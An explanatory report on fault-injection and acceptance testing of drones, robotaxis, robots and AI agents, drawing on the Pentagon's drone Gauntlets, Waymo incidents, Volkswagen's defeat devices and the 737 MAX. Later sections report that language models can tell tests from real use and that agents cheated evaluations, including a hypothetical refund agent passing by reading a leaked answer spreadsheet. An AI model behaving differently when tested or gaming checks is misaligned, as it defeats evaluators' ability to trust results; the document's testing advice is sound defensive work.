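The soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 systems (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The results officials announced don't include how strong the jamming was, which flights it reached, or how often each drone succeeded with and without it. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range category, said in its own press release that its drones had proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions".

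The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top five vendors in each category, with 8,000 for first place and 4,000 for fifth. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that Neros won the close-quarters category and came third at long range, which earned it an order for 14,000. At the long-range price in the request, $4,500 per drone, moving from fifth place to first adds $18 million to a vendor's order before munitions. Vendors therefore have good reason to want to know how the jamming affected their scores.

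### Did jamming change the ranking?

The table lists companies that took part in both main events and placed high enough in at least one to qualify for an order. A dash means the company didn't compete in that category of the second event.

| Company | Gauntlet I, overall | Gauntlet II, long range | Gauntlet II, close quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skycutter | 1 | 4 | No order |
| Neros | 2 | 3 | 1 |
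| Napatree, then Perennial | 3 | 1 | – |
| ModalAI | 4 | – | 5 |
| Auterion | 5 | No order | – |
| Ukrainian Defense Drones | 6 | No order | – |
| Griffon Aerospace | 7 | No order | No order |
| Nokturnal, then Renegade | 8 | – | No order |
| Ascent Aerosystems | 10 | No order | – |
| Swarm Defense | No order | 5 | – |
| XTEND Reality | No order | – | 3 |
| Vector | No order | – | 4 |

Two rows combine companies with different names because the companies probably entered the same drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*.

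The top four companies from Gauntlet I all won orders again, and none of the seven below them did. So the first trial seems to have identified some of the stronger vendors even without jamming. But three companies that were passed over in that trial won orders six months later.

Skycutter's results are the most surprising. In Gauntlet I it came first in the long-distance mission and second in the urban one, and observers expected jamming to favour fibre-optic drones, but it then dropped to fourth at long range and won no close-quarters order. Jamming may have had nothing to do with the drop, because Skycutter's competitors had six months to improve and two newcomers, Hyperscale and Orqa, each took a second place.

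Too much else differed between the two events to attribute any change in the table to jamming. At Gauntlet II, the long-range missions went up to twice as far, soldiers had days of training instead of two hours, and the programme banned Chinese motors and batteries. Officials pointed out that all 11 long-range systems reached 15 km at Gauntlet II, while only 24% of drones had reached 10 km at Gauntlet I. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because a system may count as having reached 15 km if it did so once, and Gauntlet II had no Georgia pine forest.

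Each system flew about 81 sorties on average, which would have been enough for a controlled comparison with and without jamming. If testers had flown 20 of each system's sorties on one fixed mission, with the jammers on for a random half, they could have spotted any drone that jamming crippled, though not small differences between drones.

### Piloted drones and autonomy

Most of the Gauntlet drones are first-person-view models, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Jamming the control link mainly tests the radio and the pilot. A fibre-optic cable can defeat that jamming without any autonomy, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well a drone's software handles a fault.

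Some of the drones fly the last part of an attack by themselves. The pilot of a Neros Archer AI selects a target, and the drone steers itself towards it, even if the link fails. Metz said many successful attacks at Gauntlet I used some form of automatic guidance. The request for Gauntlet II listed target recognition and the ability to continue after losing the link as advantages, but didn't require them.

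The Artemis drones are closer to the autonomous systems that a civilian buyer might test, since they had to navigate and recognise targets without a pilot. To test a partly autonomous drone, the buyer should cut the link at set moments, such as before the pilot selects a target, just after the selection, and when another vehicle comes into view. The buyer can then record whether the drone continues, gives up or picks the wrong target. A leaderboard position combines these different outcomes with packing size and factory capacity.

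### What combat in Ukraine adds

In Ukraine, the enemy jams drones as hard as it can, without needing a regulator's permission, and changes methods when the drones adapt. Combat can therefore reveal faults that no one thought to test for. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that Neros sent its first Archer prototypes to Ukraine in September 2023 and updated them using feedback from the front. That experience may help explain why Neros's radio did well in Alaska almost two years later.

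At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Jeanne Shaheen contrasted the six months between Gauntlets with the two weeks Ukrainian producers take to revise a drone, DroneXL reports. A jamming result from one Gauntlet could be out of date well before the next.

However, it is hard to learn from combat why a drone failed. The pilot may not know which jammer was operating, or whether there was one, and the drone's records are lost if it crashes behind enemy lines. Nobody repeats the mission with the jammer off for comparison. War can also disrupt testing. Of the two Ukrainian companies in Artemis, one met its contract's test requirements in Ukraine, but a Russian attack destroyed the other's factory before it could start testing.

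Combat experience does not guarantee a good result elsewhere either. The Ukrainian company General Cherry competed in both Gauntlets, the second time with an American partner, and won no order at either. Ukrainian Defense Drones won an order only at the first. A buyer can use reports from the front to decide which kinds of jamming to inject, then measure their effects on a test range.

S2MARTS describes a test site for the programme's third phase that would stay available for longer and might include GPS jamming. Vendors could then revise their drones in weeks instead of months. The phase's Gauntlet is due in spring 2027.

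## What a passed test can hide

A drone can pass a jamming test because the jamming never reached it. A pass can also mislead when every fault is injected as planned. For example, the vendor may have prepared for those particular faults, or someone may have helped the machine remotely.

### Faults the vendor prepared for

If the vendor of the parcel robot learns that the buyer will cover the left half of the front lens with black tape, an engineer could add a rule that stops the robot whenever the left half of the image is black, or add thousands of such images to the training data. Either change would probably get the robot through the test, but the rule would do nothing about mud on the right half of the lens. Engineers call this tuning to the test, and it need not be dishonest, since people naturally fix the failures they know about.

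Preparation by the vendor is welcome if it also helps with other faults. The Passat's camera system coped better with real mud and raindrops after training on artificially damaged images. To test for this wider benefit, the buyer needs held-out faults, which are faults from the agreed categories that the vendor has never seen. If the robot handles 40 of 40 trials with patches the vendor knew about and 29 of 40 with new ones, the buyer should take 29 of 40 as the estimate of coverage, because dirt on the street will also differ from the patches the vendor prepared for.

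A held-out fault works only once, so a retest needs a new one with a different shape, colour, position and moment of injection. A vendor can also tune the robot to a whole category of faults, such as patches on the lens. A few trials with faults from outside the agreed categories would show how the robot handles unexpected faults, though it would be unfair to let the results affect payment.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows that a repair made after a series of known incidents can still leave the problem unsolved. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software had failed to recognise the roadworks,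 given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight and slow down near them. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

Waymo cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), who said Waymo had already taken "corrective actions" after the May incidents. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, the company's only remedy for cars entering closed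 lanes was to keep them off freeways.

It isn't clear why the summer repair fell short. Waymo may have fitted it too closely to the closures of April and May, or it may have made the mistake rarer without eliminating it. Suppose the cars met 11,000 closures in those six weeks and wrongly entered 11. Their coverage would be 99.9%, and a car with that coverage has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials in a row, so even a demanding purchase test could easily have missed the problem.

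A taxi company buying such cars should still do more than repeat the May incidents. The test should include new layouts of signs and cones, as well as police slowing the traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 on 6 November. Some trials should also add a second hazard, such as a car braking in the next lane, because the recall report suggests that other hazards drew the cars into the roadworks. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A buyer who wants the same proof should define "reliably" as a number of trials and a permitted number of failures.

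### Products that recognise the test

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides on the road at up to 40 times the permitted level. The laboratories measured the emissions correctly, but a laboratory test follows a prescribed drive on rollers, which software can easily recognise.

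On 18 September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests. A week later it told manufacturers that it would start screening for such software and no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). Volkswagen had by then admitted that the software was in nearly half a million vehicles, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). Two months later, Volkswagen told the EPA that its larger diesel engines also had test-detecting software. A buyer who finds something similar in one product should therefore suspect the vendor's other products.

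A robot might perform better in tests than in service without anyone having intended it. If the vendor's engineers always used the same orange dummy, the robot's neural network may have learned to detect that dummy better than it detects people in dark coats. The buyer can check by injecting the same faults in two sets of trials, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The second set would use a dummy in everyday clothes, on a normal delivery route, with the engineers out of sight. If the robot passes 38 of 40 obvious trials and 28 of 40 disguised ones, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 41. Whether the cause is deliberate or accidental, the lower pass rate is the better guide to how the robot will perform in service.

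Language models can often tell a test from real use without any special software. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and agents' work came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best, so models released since are probably at least as good. A 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues cite found a score of 0.95 for records of agents' work.

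A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but did not test whether models do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Other experiments they summarise give some reason for concern, because models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a new model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

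The retailer can make its test of the refund agent harder to recognise. Customers called "Test User", order numbers that run from 1 to 200 and five broken tools in a row are all clues. It would be better to use real past requests with the names changed, put at most one fault in each conversation and leave many conversations without any.

The retailer can then measure how recognisable the test still is by asking a language model to sort a mixture of test conversations and real ones. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring because it would suggest that the model can't tell them apart. Both sets should come from the same agent, because Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that produced the real conversations explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. Comparing the vendor's agent with a different one could therefore mislead. The retailer could collect the real conversations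 during a short pilot in which a clerk approves every refund.

Volkswagen's diesel cars would have failed a purchase test that measured their emissions on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for robots and agents is to inject an occasional fault during normal work after delivery, with someone ready to step in, if the contract allows it.

### Agents that satisfy the checker

An agent can also meet a test's pass criteria without doing the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat in the evaluations the report examined.

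In a separate review of past evaluations, NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real setting. People confirmed every case of successful cheating reported in the review.

This could easily happen in a fault-injection test. Suppose the retailer disables the order system to see whether the refund agent reports the problem. Somebody has left a spreadsheet of the test orders on the same server, and the agent finds it, reads the price and issues the correct refund. The payment records look perfect. But the agent wouldn't have that spreadsheet in service, so the retailer still wouldn't know what it does when the order system fails.

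The retailer should keep the answers, the fault list and the scoring records where the agent can't reach them. It should also include a few tasks that no honest agent could complete. If the order system is down and the price isn't recorded anywhere else, an honest agent can only report the problem or hand the case to a clerk. Any refund the agent issues must be based on a guess or on information it shouldn't have had. These tasks would also expose an agent that answers from memory instead of using its tools.

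Somebody also has to read the logs, including those of runs that passed. If an agent cheated in 8 of 200 runs, a reviewer who reads 20 random logs has a 58% chance of seeing at least one of them, and one who reads 50 has a 90% chance. The UK AI Security Institute checked a language model against known examples of cheating, then used it to read every run. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. The retailer could do the same and have a person check every run the model flags, plus a random sample of the rest. A run in which the agent cheated should count as a failure even if the customer got the right refund.

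### Faults injected at the wrong point

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the left sensor gave a false reading, about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the first aircraft and 59 degrees higher on the second. In response, MCAS repeatedly adjusted the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to lower the nose.

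Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the test. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the controls get heavier and notice the nose drop. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. It classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four levels.

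Boeing injected the unwanted movement but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots in the simulator did not have to deal with these warnings.

The real crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the first flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The NTSB concluded that Boeing, in making its assumptions, had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. The finding was preliminary, and the NTSB acknowledges that design, training and experience also influence how pilots respond.

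The aircraft in the first crash had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew worked through three checklists, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The aircraft could therefore have passed a simulator test that injected this fault but used only one crew.

An airline testing the aircraft before buying it would have needed to put a false angle into the sensor's input, let all the resulting alarms go off, and repeat the test with several ordinary crews who didn't know what was coming.

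A robot can also pass a test because the injected fault is milder than the real one. Deleting a pedestrian from the robot's list of objects is a convenient way to imitate a covered camera, but a real cover would also hide the kerb and the landmarks that the robot uses to find its position, and it might set off alarms that distract a remote operator. A proxy that changes the price in one reply can make the refund agent's test too easy in the same way, because the agent may look the order up again, get the right price and notice the discrepancy. If the price in the database were wrong, every lookup and every invoice would show the same wrong figure.

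The buyer should therefore inject each fault as close to its real cause as possible, by taping the lens or changing the record in a test copy of the database. If this would be too dangerous or expensive, the buyer and vendor can list all the effects the real fault would have and inject them together. They could then produce the real fault once or twice and compare the logs to see whether they had left anything out.

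### Help from people the tester cannot see

A machine may pass a test because a person helped it. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, when a Waymo car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross at a dark traffic light, it waits at the junction until somebody answers, usually promptly. An observer on the pavement would see the car stop, pause and drive on, and couldn't tell whether a person had been involved. Waymo is open about this help, but a tester who scored only the car's movements would still attribute the person's judgement to the car.

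If the machine alone has coverage *c* and people rescue a share *h* of the cases it would mishandle, the tester measures

c + (1 − c)h.

If a robot handles 80% of faults alone and staff rescue it from 90% of the rest, its coverage appears to be 98%. When the staff are busy or the data link fails, 20% of faults go unhandled instead of 2%.

Asking a person for help is often a good response to a fault, so the buyer shouldn't forbid it, but the test should measure how much the robot depends on it. The vendor should disclose every remote connection, and the tester should record each contact, what the person did and how long the robot waited. The tester should also run some trials with the connection cut. The buyer should find out how many robots each staff member looks after, since a vendor can assign three people to one robot for the week of the test.

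Heavy traffic can reveal that people are secretly doing some of a software agent's work. If the refund agent answers difficult requests within seconds when they arrive one at a time, but takes hours when 300 arrive together at three in the morning, people may be handling them. Slow computers could also cause the delay, so the retailer should ask to see the logs before accusing anyone.

After the San Francisco power cut, California's DMV said it was developing safety and accountability rules for remote fleet operators, according to CBT News.

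### One fault, many machines

The power cut of 20 December 2025 also shows that a test of one vehicle leaves out the effect of fleet size. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and it found that having vehicles ask for confirmation had worked well in smaller outages. It had introduced this practice when its fleet was smaller.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose well above normal and the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Over the whole period, its cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis therefore seems to count stops rather than cars. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops,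 and Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold; one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. So the event that overloaded the cars' help desk also overloaded the line the city needed to get the cars moved. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response.

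Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

A simple calculation shows why a small trial can miss all this. Suppose *N* robots share a help desk that can answer *X* requests a minute, and each robot works for *Z* minutes on average between requests. Once the staff are busy all the time, the average time from a request to its answer is

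N/X − Z.

A fleet of 100 robots might share two members of staff, who each take a minute to answer a request for help. On a normal day each robot asks for help every two hours and gets an answer in little more than a minute. During a power cut each robot asks after ten minutes of driving. The staff can answer only two requests a minute, so each robot gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 40. With 200 robots and the same staff, the wait would be 90 minutes. A test of ten robots under the same conditions would not show the buyer this problem, because they would still get answers in little more than a minute.

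A purchase test would have needed many simultaneous requests, but not a hundred robots on the street. A program could send the help desk simulated requests from 90 robots while ten real ones face a dark crossing or a lost data link. Meanwhile, the buyer could call the vendor's emergency line and time the answer. San Francisco has asked regulators to require something similar, with tabletop exercises and, where a city asks for them, exercises on the road. The requirements would grow with the fleet.

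The calculation also shows which repairs would help. Waymo now marks a region as blacked out, so its cars there need to ask less often. If each of the 100 robots asked once an hour instead of every ten minutes, two staff could keep up, with waits of a few minutes. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests, which should let it suspend service or call in more staff sooner. The buyer should repeat the test after such a repair, and again before doubling the fleet.

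### Do test results predict performance in service?

A buyer wants to know whether products that do well under injected faults also do well in service. Much of the published work on fault injection does not answer this. The papers on ASTAA, DriveFI, FADE and MCP-Injector report what happened during testing but include no follow-up of a tested product over months of ordinary use.

Their results offer some indirect evidence about whether tests predict failures in use. Most of the failures that FADE's developers found in simulation recurred with a real vehicle, but the developers had to recreate the situations deliberately. ASTAA found a flaw in a robot arm a few weeks before its developers triggered the same flaw by accident. That test did predict a failure in use, but it is only one case and can't show how many of the other flaws would have mattered. The Passat experiments are less encouraging,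 since tests on recorded data predicted failures on the road only moderately well.

Crash statistics would not answer the question either. Waymo puts its rate of injury crashes at 82% below that of human drivers, Potter notes, while California considers the same company's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. Both can be true, because most miles involve neither roadworks nor a power cut. A study would have to record how the machines respond in service to each kind of fault and compare this with the coverage measured beforehand.

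A study comparing test scores with performance in service would also face a selection problem. Buyers reject products that fail, so the ones that reach service have similar, high scores. The study might then find little relation between scores and performance even if the test had kept out every dangerous product. Repairs make this worse, because a vendor who fixes a fault after the trial delivers a different product from the one tested. A pilot could widen the range of scores by including some products that narrowly failed, provided that a person walked beside each robot.

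A buyer with a large fleet can roughly compare the test with field results without waiting for researchers. Under the invented fault profile, 50 parcel robots working 12 hours a day would meet about 72 dirty cameras a month. If the acceptance test measured 95% coverage for this fault, the robots should mishandle three or four cases a month. If they mishandle 12, the test was almost certainly too optimistic.

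The robots' own logs are not enough for this count, because a robot doesn't log a dirty lens it fails to detect. The staff who clean the robots should photograph every dirty lens and check whether the robot had raised an alarm. Each dirty lens without an alarm is a silent failure.
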